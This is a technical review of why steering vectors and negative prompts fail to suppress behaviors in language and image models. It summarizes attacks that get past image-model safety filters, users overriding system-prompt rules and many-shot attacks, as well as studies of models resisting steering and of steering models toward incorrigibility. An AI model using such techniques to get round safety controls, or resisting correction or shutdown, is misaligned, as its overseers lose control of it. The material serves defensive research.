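The log-odds of a behavior are easier to measure in language models than in image models. Before picking a token, a language model gives each candidate a score called a logit, and the difference between two answers' logits is the log-odds of one against the other. With an image model, researchers usually have to generate images and count how many show the behavior. If ten out of ten images of nurses show women, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the log-odds are at least 8 would take about 9,000 images in a row with the unwanted content.

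A rate can also mix two quantities. In another test by Yang and colleagues, in which a user disputes the model's correct answers, SmolLM3's sycophancy rate fell from 66% to 53% during supervised fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate of changed answers conflates how far a user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. A claim that lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 2 overturns an answer that started at 1 but not one that started at 4. Post-training mostly changes this firmness, so a falling rate need not mean that users' claims have less influence.

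### Why clarity is a separate property

A model can show a behavior almost every time and still represent it clearly. Yang and colleagues' three finished models agreed with users on more than 90% of opinion questions, yet a steering vector could either increase or decrease sycophancy in each model.

Braun and colleagues studied why this works for some behaviors and not for others. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior, such as preferring $10 now to $100 next week. For each behavior, they computed a steering vector from 250 pairs of activations in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured success by the change in the log-odds of the answer that matched the behavior. This separates the vector's effect from the model's initial preference, so it is close to measuring a without b.

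They also varied the texts that produced the activations. A text could include the answer itself, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. That gives eight combinations, but with none of the three, both texts in a pair would be identical, so seven remain. On average, all seven prompt types moved the answers in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. With every type, a substantial share of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that their answers moved the wrong way. Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

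To measure how well a behavior's activation differences agreed with one another, Braun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. Behaviors with higher similarities responded more to steering and had fewer anti-steerable questions.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that expands on the study, Braun (2025) explains how disagreement among the differences weakens the steering vector. If one pair gives the difference (2, 0) and another gives (0, 2), each difference has a length of 2, but their average, (1, 1), has a length of about 1.4. If the second difference were (−2, 0), the average would be zero. Individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long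 for the least steerable. If all differences for a behavior had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviors, the vector therefore matches a typical pair only loosely.

Raising the agreement artificially doesn't seem to improve steering. When Braun used texts with instructions but no answers, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full dataset, but those vectors steered no better than the others. This may be because the agreement partly reflects the wording of the instructions, which has little to do with the behavior. Braun also notes that the original finding is a correlation. High agreement and successful steering could both result from the model having one coherent direction for the behavior.

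### Does separation predict success?

Braun and colleagues found a second predictor, which is how well the activations with and without the behavior separate along the steering vector. They measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = distance between the two means / √(average of the two variances)

Suppose that for one behavior the means are 4 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 4, so d′ is 1. For another, the means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, so d′ is 4. The second behavior's groups are much better separated even though their means are closer, because the groups hardly overlap. Across the 36 behaviors, steering tended to be more successful when d′ was higher.

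Bas and Novak seem to have found the opposite. They computed vectors for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, writing styles, and impersonations of pirates and public figures. They concluded that vector separation doesn't predict steering performance, because the correlation between the two was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

But the two studies used different predictors and outcomes. Bas and Novak's predictor was the size of the difference between activations, not divided by the spread, so they would have ranked the two invented behaviors above in the opposite order. Part of their text instead describes the predictor as a difference in trait scores, which makes the comparison less certain. Their outcome was the average trait score after steering, whereas Braun and colleagues used the change that steering caused. A final score depends on both b and a,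 so a model that is already very agreeable will score high for agreeableness even if the vector does nothing.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, help to reconcile the results. They tested six models on 38 datasets and measured how steeply the log-odds changed with steering strength. Their separation measure was the squared distance between the means divided by the total variance of the two groups. It correlated with steerability at r = 0.76. They then tested the parts separately on the persona datasets, which cover personality traits and beliefs:

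| Model | Squared distance alone | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, the distance alone had no linear relationship with success, but the distance divided by the variance had a strong one. This explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all. When Bhattarai and Alhanai compared ranks instead of raw values, the distance alone still had a correlation of 0.49 in this model, against −0.12 in Bas and Novak's study. The different outcome measures and the wider range of behaviors may account for the rest.

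Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations in which they knew a concept's true direction. Their separation measure closely tracked how well the computed vector matched that direction (rank correlation 0.91). This supports the idea that poorly separated behaviors are hard to steer because the vector points the wrong way. However, most of the evidence on separation comes from multiple-choice questions, and Braun's per-question results come from adding vectors, so this evidence is less informative about suppression in free-form text.

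### When the model recognizes the concept poorly

Negative prompts have a similar weakness. They work only if the network's prediction for the negative prompt points toward the unwanted content, and in ordinary image models it often doesn't. Desai and Vasconcelos describe a user who wants a picture of a cat and a dog and finds no obvious negative prompt that helps. After several attempts, the user notices that the model keeps drawing brown objects and tries "brown". Even a negative prompt that works for one random starting image may fail for another. Desai and Vasconcelos suspect that the model's understanding of words only roughly matches people's.

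Unlearning can make this mismatch worse. It is a form of fine-tuning that changes a model's weights so that it stops producing certain content. In a NeurIPS workshop paper, *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found that using a negative prompt with an unlearned model often adds very little protection.

Shin and colleagues took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had unlearned nudity to different degrees and combined each with two existing defenses. Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts a prediction for unwanted text, while SAFREE edits the encoded prompt to move it away from such text. Both normally rely on a list of phrases, such as "nudity" and "erotic art". Shin and colleagues replaced the phrases with a learned embedding, a set of numbers that takes the place of an encoded word. They generated 77 nude images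 with the original model, then adjusted the embedding until the unlearned model could predict the noise in those images well. This took about 15 minutes and left the model's weights unchanged.

The table gives the share of 95 adversarial prompts for which a detector found no nudity. A higher share is better, and a larger β means weaker unlearning.

| β | Unlearning only | Safe Latent Diffusion, phrases | Safe Latent Diffusion, learned | SAFREE, phrases | SAFREE, learned |
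|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90% | 95% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| 500 | 93% | 94% | 98% | 84% | 97% |
| 1000 | 72% | 72% | 99% | 68% | 96% |
| 2000 | 44% | 48% | 94% | 57% | 95% |

The phrases usually made little difference and sometimes made the defense worse. The learned embedding worked at every setting, so the models could still represent nudity and the subtraction still worked. According to Shin and colleagues, unlearning had taught the models to ignore the explicit words, but adversarial prompts could still elicit the content in other ways. An embedding learned from one unlearned version also worked on the others.

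An earlier result supports this explanation. In Choi and colleagues' tests of the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, a constant-weight negative prompt cut the success rate of similar attacks from 90% to 17%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings.

However, "ineffective" is too strong a word for the results on violence. With the weakest unlearning, only 19% of images passed as safe without another defense. Phrases raised this to 58% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 57% with SAFREE, and the learned embedding raised it to 76% and 83%, respectively. The learned embedding also made the images less similar to those from the original model, though some of that difference is probably unavoidable when the original images contain nudity or violence.

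Language models can also contain information that a simple subtraction doesn't reach. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to check which token they would produce. Concepts detectable with the logit lens were usually easy to steer. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward a continent raised the probability of the target answer by as much as 0.77. Parity concepts, such as whether a number is even, were almost undetectable with the logit lens, and steering typically changed their probability by less than 0.01.

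Billa distinguishes between concepts that are absent from a layer and concepts that are present in a form the output step can't use. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover more than 70% of the answers in five kinds of task, from arithmetic to geography. The logit lens recovered none, and steering had no effect there, working only in later layers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a similar gap for a type of error on medical exam questions. A trained classifier could detect the error with more than 80% accuracy, but steering along the classifier's direction lowered the model's exam score by 0.4 points in one test.

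The logit lens isn't reliable for every kind of vector, though. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a language model carry out a task. Some steered the model with more than 90% accuracy even though the logit lens decoded them into incoherent lists of tokens. Only 3 of 72 cases had a vector that the logit lens could decode but that didn't steer the model.

Negative prompts on unlearned image models and steering vectors can fail in ways that look alike, but the causes are partly different. In the image models, a good direction existed, but the words in the negative prompt no longer produced it. Steering vectors usually come from examples of the behavior, so they don't depend on a single word. They fail when the average of the examples isn't a good direction, or when no single direction would work for all inputs.

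It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. For behaviors that were poorly separated along the steering vector, Braun found other directions that separated the training activations completely. This is only weak evidence that a better steering vector was available, because with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even meaningless ones. The medical results also show that a direction that detects a behavior may not control it.

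### A high rate with a poor direction

The hardest case should be a behavior with a high b and a small a. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the steering strength needed to bring a behavior down to 50% is b divided by a. With invented values, this gives:

| Unsteered rate | Clear direction (a = 1.5) | Poor direction (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 73% (b = 1) | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 98% (b = 4) | 2.7 | 13.3 |

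In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held only up to a steering strength of about 3, even for the personas that followed it best. A clear direction could therefore halve the rate of a 98% behavior within that range. The poor direction would need more than four times that strength, so the model's answers would probably become random before the rate was halved.

The medical errors don't quite fit this case, because the model answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. The weakly unlearned image model comes closer. Under attack, it produced nudity for 56% of prompts, and Safe Latent Diffusion with a list of phrases reduced this only to 52%. Using the learned embedding instead of the list reduced it to 6%. Developers of such a model would gain more from finding a better direction to subtract than from subtracting the poor one more strongly.

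## When the behavior outweighs the subtraction

Subtracting even a good direction fails if the prompt or the model's default adds more of the behavior than the subtraction removes. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 750 adversarial prompts for violent images, and 99.6% of them succeeded. With the negative prompt "violence, blood", 94.8% still did. Negative prompts worked much better against nudity, but about a third of the attacks in one set still succeeded.

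Jain and colleagues trace such failures to guidance collapse, in which the prompt and the negative prompt lead to nearly the same noise prediction, leaving almost nothing to subtract. A steering vector can't vanish this way because it is the same for every input. Yet language models still show some behaviors after developers subtract a vector for those behaviors.

### How guidance collapses

The standard negative-prompt rule is

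guided prediction = negative prediction + s × (prompt prediction − negative prediction)

where s is the guidance scale. Each prediction is a list of numbers, so the difference between two of them has a length. Let δ be the length of the difference between the prompt prediction and the negative prediction. Moving the negative prediction to the left side of the equation and taking lengths gives

distance between guided and negative predictions = s × δ

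With a guidance scale of 7.5, a common default, this works out as follows:

| Gap between the two predictions (δ) | Distance of the guided prediction from the negative one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the guided prediction equals the negative prediction. The sampler then draws whatever the negative prompt describes, so a negative prompt for nudity acts as an ordinary prompt for nudity. This happens whenever the network makes similar predictions from the two texts, even if the texts don't resemble each other. The log-odds formula for negative prompts gives the same result.

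Jain and colleagues tested whether attacks close the gap by measuring it at every denoising step for benign prompts and for one set of adversarial prompts meant to produce nudity. The gap was smaller for the adversarial prompts throughout. It fell below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for adversarial prompts and 0.10 for benign ones. Collapse is therefore more common under attack, but it is usually partial, because the gap stayed at 1.0 or above about 61% of the time.

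A small gap is also ambiguous. It could mean that the prompt implies nudity as strongly as the negative prompt does, or that neither text has much effect on the network at that step. Choi and colleagues separate these cases in their own method, Concept Removal Guidance, by bringing in the prediction for the empty prompt:

presence score = (distance from prompt to empty prediction)² − (distance from prompt to negative prediction)²

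Suppose the prompt prediction is 0.5 away from the negative prediction. If it is 4 away from the empty-prompt prediction, the score is 16 − 0.25 = 15.75, which suggests that the unwanted content is present. If it is only 0.5 away from the empty-prompt prediction, the score is 0. The method adds up evidence of this kind over the steps so far and leaves the prediction unchanged while the total is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it subtracts more as the total rises. A smaller gap between the prompt and negative predictions weakens the standard rule, but here it raises the score and so favors more subtraction.

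### Why violence looks harder to suppress than nudity

Jain and colleagues compared attack success rates with no defense, with a standard negative prompt, and with TraSCE, their modified form of negative prompting. The table shows these rates, and its last two columns convert the changes into log-odds.

| Unwanted content and prompt set | No defense | Negative prompt | TraSCE | Fall in log-odds, negative prompt | Fall in log-odds, TraSCE |
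|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell (77) | 85% | 18% | 1% | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell (38) | 87% | 28% | 2% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell (16) | 94% | 35% | 2% | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | 96% | 44% | 17% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Nudity, P4D | 99% | 24% | 4% | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Nudity, UnLearnDiffAtk | 70% | 8% | 0.7% | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 99.6% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 2.6 | 5.5 |

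The negative prompt lowered the log-odds of violence nearly as much as it lowered those of most of the nudity attacks, but the percentage of violence attacks that succeeded hardly changed. The main difference is that violence started higher. Without a defense, its log-odds were about 5.5, so even a fall of 3.3 would have left a success rate of 90%. TraSCE also lowered the log-odds of violence by about as much as those of nudity, but half of the violence attacks still worked.

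This calculation is rough because an average rate can hide large differences between prompts, and because only about three of the 750 violence prompts failed without a defense, which makes the starting log-odds uncertain. Jain and colleagues treat the violence results as indicative, since violence has no clear boundary and the automatic detector makes mistakes. But the difficulty is not specific to negative prompts. Five methods that change the model's weights also left success rates for violence between 86% and 100%, although two of them had reduced the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell nudity attacks to 13% or less.

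The table also casts some doubt on guidance collapse as the whole explanation. If the subtraction shrank as attacks grew stronger, the sets with the highest undefended rates should show the smallest falls in log-odds. The violence set fits this pattern, but the nudity sets don't. Log-odds fell by 3.3 for both a nudity set that started at 70% and one that started at 96%, and by more for the one that started at 99%. For each nudity set as a whole, the negative prompt acted much like a constant shift of about 3 units. Collapse could still determine which individual prompts get through. To test this, researchers would need to compare the gaps of successful and failed attacks, whereas Jain and colleagues compared those of adversarial and benign prompts.

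### Changing what the sampler falls back on

The main change in TraSCE is to start from a different prediction:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + s × (prompt prediction − negative prediction)

This is the slower, three-prediction version of negative prompting that practitioners did not adopt. If the prompt and negative predictions coincide, the second term is still zero, but the sampler is left with the prediction for an empty prompt, so it draws an image of nothing in particular, whereas the standard rule would draw the unwanted content. Jain and colleagues call the starting prediction an anchor and this version unconditional anchoring.

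Expressing each rule relative to the empty-prompt prediction shows how close the two are. In both, the sampler adds a multiple of (prompt − empty) and subtracts a multiple of (negative − empty):

| Rule | Multiple added for the prompt | Multiple subtracted for the negative prompt | Result if the two predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard negative prompt | s | s − 1 | Negative prediction |
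| Unconditional anchor | s | s | Empty-prompt prediction |
| Separate weights, with more on the negative prompt | w | More than w | A prediction pushed away from the unwanted content |

At any guidance scale, the unconditional anchor subtracts exactly one more copy of (negative − empty) than the standard rule does. When the positive and negative predictions are far apart, the extra copy makes little difference, since the standard rule already subtracts 6.5 copies at a scale of 7.5. When the two predictions coincide, the extra copy makes the unconditional anchor return the empty-prompt prediction instead of the negative one.

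In the earlier two-image example, the log-odds of a mustache were 5.5 for the prompt "Charlie Chaplin" and 6 for "mustache". With a guidance scale of 3, the standard rule left a mustache in 99% of the portraits. If the log-odds for an empty prompt are −2, the unconditional anchor gives −2 + 3 × (5.5 − 6) = −3.5, or a mustache in 3% of the portraits. However, the empty prompt doesn't mention Chaplin either, so as the gap between the two prompts' predictions closes, the sampler loses the bowler hat along with the mustache. That is acceptable when the prompt is an attack, but not when the user wants a portrait of Chaplin without his mustache.

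The anchor also offers little protection against the model's own defaults. With an empty prompt, the model draws what it tends to draw by default, so falling back on that prediction could restore a bias such as the skew toward white people that Balestri measured. Jain and colleagues tested content introduced by the prompts, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Before each denoising step, the second part of TraSCE nudges the half-finished image to narrow the gap between the prompt and negative predictions, so that the sampler falls back further toward the empty-prompt prediction. To leave benign prompts alone, it multiplies the nudge by a factor that shrinks quickly as the gap grows. At the setting used for nudity, the factor is 0.88 for a gap of 0.5 and about 0.0003 for a gap of 4.

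Jain and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. They measured FID on images generated from 10,000 harmless captions, and the undefended model scored 16.7.

| Anchor | Gap-closing step | Ring-A-Bell (77) | Ring-A-Bell (38) | Ring-A-Bell (16) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prediction | No | 18% | 28% | 35% | 18.3 |
| Negative prediction | Yes | 11% | 11% | 14% | 18.5 |
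| Empty-prompt prediction | No | 4% | 11% | 12% | 18.6 |
| Empty-prompt prediction | Yes | 1% | 2% | 2% | 17.4 |

Changing only the anchor cut the success rate by well over half in every set. The two versions of negative prompting therefore perform differently under attack, even if they look alike in everyday use.

The second row is harder to explain. The success rate fell from 35% to 14% in the last set, although according to the theory of guidance collapse, closing the gap should push the sampler toward nudity when the negative prediction is the anchor. One possible reason is that the extra step alters the image as well as the prediction, and may move the image to a region where the adversarial prompt has little influence. Whatever the reason, part of TraSCE's effectiveness doesn't come from the mechanism that motivated it.

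Jain and colleagues also tried simpler designs. One switched on the anchored negative prompt only at steps where the gap was below a threshold. A threshold of 1.0 let through 16% of attacks in the middle Ring-A-Bell set. A threshold of 3.0 blocked all of them, but FID rose to 25.2. Replacing the gap-closing step with guidance from a nudity detector worked about as well as the original on that set but damaged the images far more, with an FID of 51.7.

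The complete method also worked on FLUX.1-dev, a newer image model with a different architecture. Attack success rates on the three Ring-A-Bell sets fell from 82–83% to 3–9%, and FID rose by only 1. TraSCE's advantage over a standard negative prompt was less consistent for artists' styles, where the prompts named the artist openly. An automated judge still recognized Van Gogh's style in 47% of images with the negative prompt and in 41% with TraSCE. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, the figures were 25% and 10%.

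TraSCE takes 14.3 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 5.5 for a standard negative prompt, mostly because of the gap-closing step. It can also make images for nonsensical prompts less coherent, and it damages other objects when used to remove one kind.

### Why a higher guidance scale can backfire

Jain and colleagues found that raising the guidance scale with the standard rule made the attacks more successful. In the middle Ring-A-Bell set, the success rate rose from 28% to 49%. It also rose in the other two sets, and FID worsened from 18.3 to 25.3. This happened even though a higher scale increases the distance from the negative prediction, s × δ. If the gap is 0.5, for example, raising the scale from 7.5 to 20 increases that distance from 3.75 to 10.

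Their explanation is that the gap never closes completely under attack, and a higher guidance scale also amplifies the influence of the adversarial prompt. The log-odds formula shows how this could happen: guided log-odds = negative-prompt log-odds + guidance scale × (prompt log-odds − negative-prompt log-odds). If nudity has log-odds of 5 under the prompt and 6 under the negative prompt, a higher guidance scale suppresses it more. If it has log-odds of 7 under the prompt, the difference becomes positive, and a higher scale makes nudity more likely. A scale of 7.5 gives 6 + 7.5 × 1 = 13.5, and a scale of 20 gives 26. Some adversarial prompts may imply nudity more strongly than a short list of words such as "naked" and "topless" does.

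This failure occurs because the difference points the wrong way, rather than being too short as it is in a collapse. Increasing its length makes the problem worse.

In principle, giving the negative prompt its own weight avoids both problems, because the difference between the negative and empty-prompt predictions doesn't depend on the user's prompt. Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, used such a rule on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and increasing the weight suppressed more attacks. The Ring-A-Bell (16) attacks succeeded 95.8% of the time without a negative prompt, 20.0% with a negative weight of 7.5, and 0% with a weight of 15. On the P4D prompts, the success rate fell from 96.0% to 29.8% and then 5.3% at the same weights. Images for harmless prompts also got worse as the weight rose.

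### When a request outweighs a steering vector

For language models, the closest equivalent to these attacks is a user asking for behavior that a developer is trying to suppress. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors with written instructions in this situation. They trained the vectors with Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which uses pairs of answers to the same question, one with a concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more likely, and removing the activation's component along it makes the answer without the concept more likely. To suppress a concept, they subtracted a fixed multiple of the vector.

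Their suppression score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for avoiding the concept, answering the question and writing fluently, so a model that avoids the concept by producing nonsense scores poorly. In the first test, another language model rewrote ordinary questions so that the answers would naturally include the concept. The written defense was a system prompt with an instruction to avoid the concept.

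The second test used 20 formatting and style rules, such as including emojis or writing only in capital letters. Wu and colleagues first tested plain requests for the forbidden style, then requests in which the user told the model to ignore its instructions. The table shows the results for the two larger models, with the system prompt placed before the user's request.

| Test | Model | System prompt | RePS vector |
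|---|---|---|---|
| 100 concepts, request evokes the concept | Gemma 3 12B | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 100 concepts, request evokes the concept | Gemma 3 27B | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| 20 rules, request evokes the style | Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| 20 rules, request evokes the style | Gemma 3 27B | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 20 rules, user overrides the instruction | Gemma 3 12B | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 20 rules, user overrides the instruction | Gemma 3 27B | 0.28 | 0.73 |

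For the 100 concepts, the written instruction suppressed better than the vector. The vector did much better when users tried to override the instruction, but that test used the 20 rules, where the vector was already ahead before any attack. The kind of behavior therefore explains part of the reversal. Comparing how much each defense lost on the same rules measures robustness more fairly. The override cut the system prompt's score by 44% in the smaller model and 64% in the larger one, and the vector's score by 21% and 24%.

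The difference makes sense, because an instruction in the system prompt is text, and a user can write text that contradicts it. Wu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to this attack, probably because they also follow the user's instructions better. Moving the developer's instruction after the user's request didn't help, and the 27B model's score still fell from 0.82 to 0.14 when users tried to override the instruction. A user's message can't delete a steering vector, but a stronger request can raise the behavior's log-odds, so more of the behavior remains if the vector's strength is unchanged. Steering's drop of about a fifth to a quarter fits this account, although the score also includes fluency and relevance, so it can't be converted into log-odds.

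Subtracting a vector can suppress a behavior without changing the model's description of its output. In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 12B to explain, using only capital letters, how to wrap a present. With the capital-letters vector subtracted, the model wrote with normal capitalization but introduced its answer as a guide "using all capital letters".

Wu and colleagues also tried many-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains up to 200 questions answered in the forbidden style. The vector resisted these attacks much better than a system prompt placed at the beginning, and about as well as one repeated after the user's request, though the model often revealed the repeated instruction in its answer. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, enough examples outweigh any fixed subtraction, but 200 examples did not make the vector worse than the best prompt-based defense.

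In Gemma 3 12B, the vectors worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular foreign language, but less well against double line breaks between paragraphs, the past tense and the passive voice. The model rarely produces anything in the first group by default, while chatbots constantly produce double line breaks, at least. A strong default may resist subtraction, but the vectors for common features may also be worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that if the model's ordinary answers already contain a feature, the pairs of training answers differ less, so the vector captures the feature less well.

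### Models that recover from steering

A language model might also actively resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts its own answer under steering, writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the question, even though the steering continues. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

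They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while adding a vector for an unrelated topic. The vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many directions, often with a recognizable meaning. For each vector, they chose a strength at which the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, then looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt.

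In one case, Llama was steered with a vector for body positions and answered a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, raising its score from 0 to 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved in 3.8%. Each of the four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1%.

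None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering, so steering caused the restarts. But the off-topic text that steering produced was enough to trigger a restart even without the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of Llama continue the off-topic openings of steered answers, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. The vector made correction harder, since Llama with steering restarted in 2–3% of comparable cases and only about half of those restarts helped.

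The controls explain only part of the recovery. After a restart, Llama's text scored 54.5 on a simpler relevance scale, with the steering still on. When the researchers instead gave Llama an equally long on-topic opening, its continuation under the same steering scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without any opening. Having relevant text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the model that counteract the vector.

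The researchers also found 26 autoencoder directions associated with the restarts. Removing them lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random directions of similar activity did not lower it. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 directions reduced the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three responses out of some 240. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles produced a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoders. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

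All these tests added an unrelated topic, and none subtracted a behavior. Models would probably resist subtraction less. When a vector makes a model talk about body positions in an answer about probability, the text contains an obvious error. If subtracting a sycophancy vector makes the model disagree with a user, the answer is still on-topic and may be better. McKenzie and colleagues excluded abstract directions, such as one for diplomatically rejecting a request, because models have trouble recognizing their effects as abnormal. Endogenous steering resistance is evidence that a model can partly undo an intervention, but it explains little about why sycophancy often survives subtraction. Even in the model that showed it most, more than 96% of responses didn't recover in this way.

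### A strong default that gave way

*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a strong default was easy to change, which suggests that a high unsteered rate is not enough to defeat a steering vector. The paper is mainly about how errors in the training examples affect a steering vector. One of its six test behaviors was corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct, modify or shut it down.

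Three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters were all highly corrigible without steering, especially the two larger ones. Steering them away from corrigibility still had a strong effect, while steering them further toward it changed less. A vector for incorrigibility is the corrigibility vector with its sign reversed, so adding it subtracts the corrigibility vector. The experiment was therefore a direct test of subtractive steering, which worked despite the models' strong default.

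The asymmetry also doesn't fit the log-odds model. Anderson and colleagues measured log-odds as the difference in logits between two answers. If steering shifted the log-odds by a constant amount, equal steps in either direction should have had equal effects. The models may already have preferred the corrigible answers about as strongly as they could, leaving more room to move down than up. A strong default would then be easier to weaken than the log-odds model predicts.

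The result shows what is possible more than what is typical. Anderson and colleagues chose behaviors that were known to respond well to steering, so corrigibility probably has an unusually clear direction in these models. They also used multiple-choice questions, and a change in logits doesn't show that a model would resist shutdown in a conversation or while carrying out a task. Still, like Yang and colleagues' reductions in sycophancy, the result shows that steering can change a behavior even when its unsteered rate is high.

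### A fixed push and a vanishing one

Steering vectors and negative prompts can fail for the same reason. Each lowers the log-odds of a behavior by a limited amount, so the behavior remains common if its log-odds start high enough. The violence attacks on Stable Diffusion fit this description, and so does the partial loss of suppression when users pressed Gemma to break a rule.

Guidance collapse is an additional cause that plain steering vectors don't have. What separates the methods is how the amount they subtract changes as the behavior becomes stronger:

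| Method | Amount subtracted as the behavior becomes stronger |
|---|---|
| Subtracting a steering vector | Stays the same |
| Removing the activation's component along the vector | Grows |
| Standard negative prompt | Shrinks toward zero as the prompt prediction approaches the negative one |
| Negative prompt measured against the empty prompt | Doesn't depend directly on the prompt, but fades once the image clearly shows the content |

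Language models weaken a fixed vector somewhat because their layers rescale activations before using them, so the same vector has less effect on an activation with a larger norm. But a stronger request for the behavior doesn't cancel the vector.

Increasing the strength is a practical way to tell the causes apart. If the only problem is that a fixed push is too small, a larger push should help until the output breaks down. This happened when Chang, Kim and Choi raised the separate weight on the negative prompt. But when Jain and colleagues raised the guidance scale in the standard rule, more attacks succeeded. Both experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacks meant to produce nudity, so the difference more likely comes from the formula than from image models in general.

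## When the unwanted feature is bound to a wanted one

Stronger steering works only if the unwanted feature can change without affecting the wanted one. If the two are bound together, subtracting the unwanted feature can fail in two ways. The wanted concept can keep reintroducing it, which is why the mustache remains in a portrait of Chaplin. Or subtraction can remove something wanted as well, so that the man in the portrait no longer looks like Chaplin.

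Both failures can come from the same overlap. Suppose a model represents a wanted concept with the direction (1, 0) and an unwanted one with (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. An activation with one unit of each is (1.6, 0.8), which measures 1.6 along either direction. A developer could remove everything along the unwanted direction. Or they could protect the wanted concept by removing only the part of the unwanted direction that lies at right angles to it:

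| | Along the wanted direction | Along the unwanted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Everything along the unwanted direction removed | 0.64 | 0 |
| Only the part at right angles removed | 1.6 | 0.96 |

Full removal lowers the wanted concept's reading by 60%, and the protected version leaves 60% of the unwanted concept's reading in place. In this example, pushing further along the protected direction could remove the rest, because there is only one wanted concept to protect, whereas a real model has many.

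### Where an image model keeps the mustache

Li and colleagues' test with the prompt "a man without glasses" showed that Stable Diffusion's text encoder copies information about the glasses into the padding. The encoder always returns 77 embeddings, one per position. This prompt fills four positions, a start symbol takes one, and padding takes the other 72. The padding embeddings are nearly identical, and each carries the content of the whole prompt.

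Their method, SuppressEOT, stacks the padding embeddings and the embedding of "glasses" into a matrix, then uses singular value decomposition to split it into patterns ranked by strength. The strongest patterns held the unwanted content, so the method shrinks these the most by multiplying each strength σ by e^(−σ). A strength of 5 falls to 0.03, while a strength of 0.1 falls only to 0.09. The method then adjusts the embeddings during generation to weaken the model's attention to the glasses. Because this could also suppress wanted objects, Li and colleagues added a term that preserves attention to the rest of the prompt.

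For 100 captions of everyday photographs, SuppressEOT lowered the detection score of the unwanted object from 0.45 to 0.13, about the same as a negative prompt (0.14). For cars, it lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.04, while a negative prompt lowered it only to 0.51.

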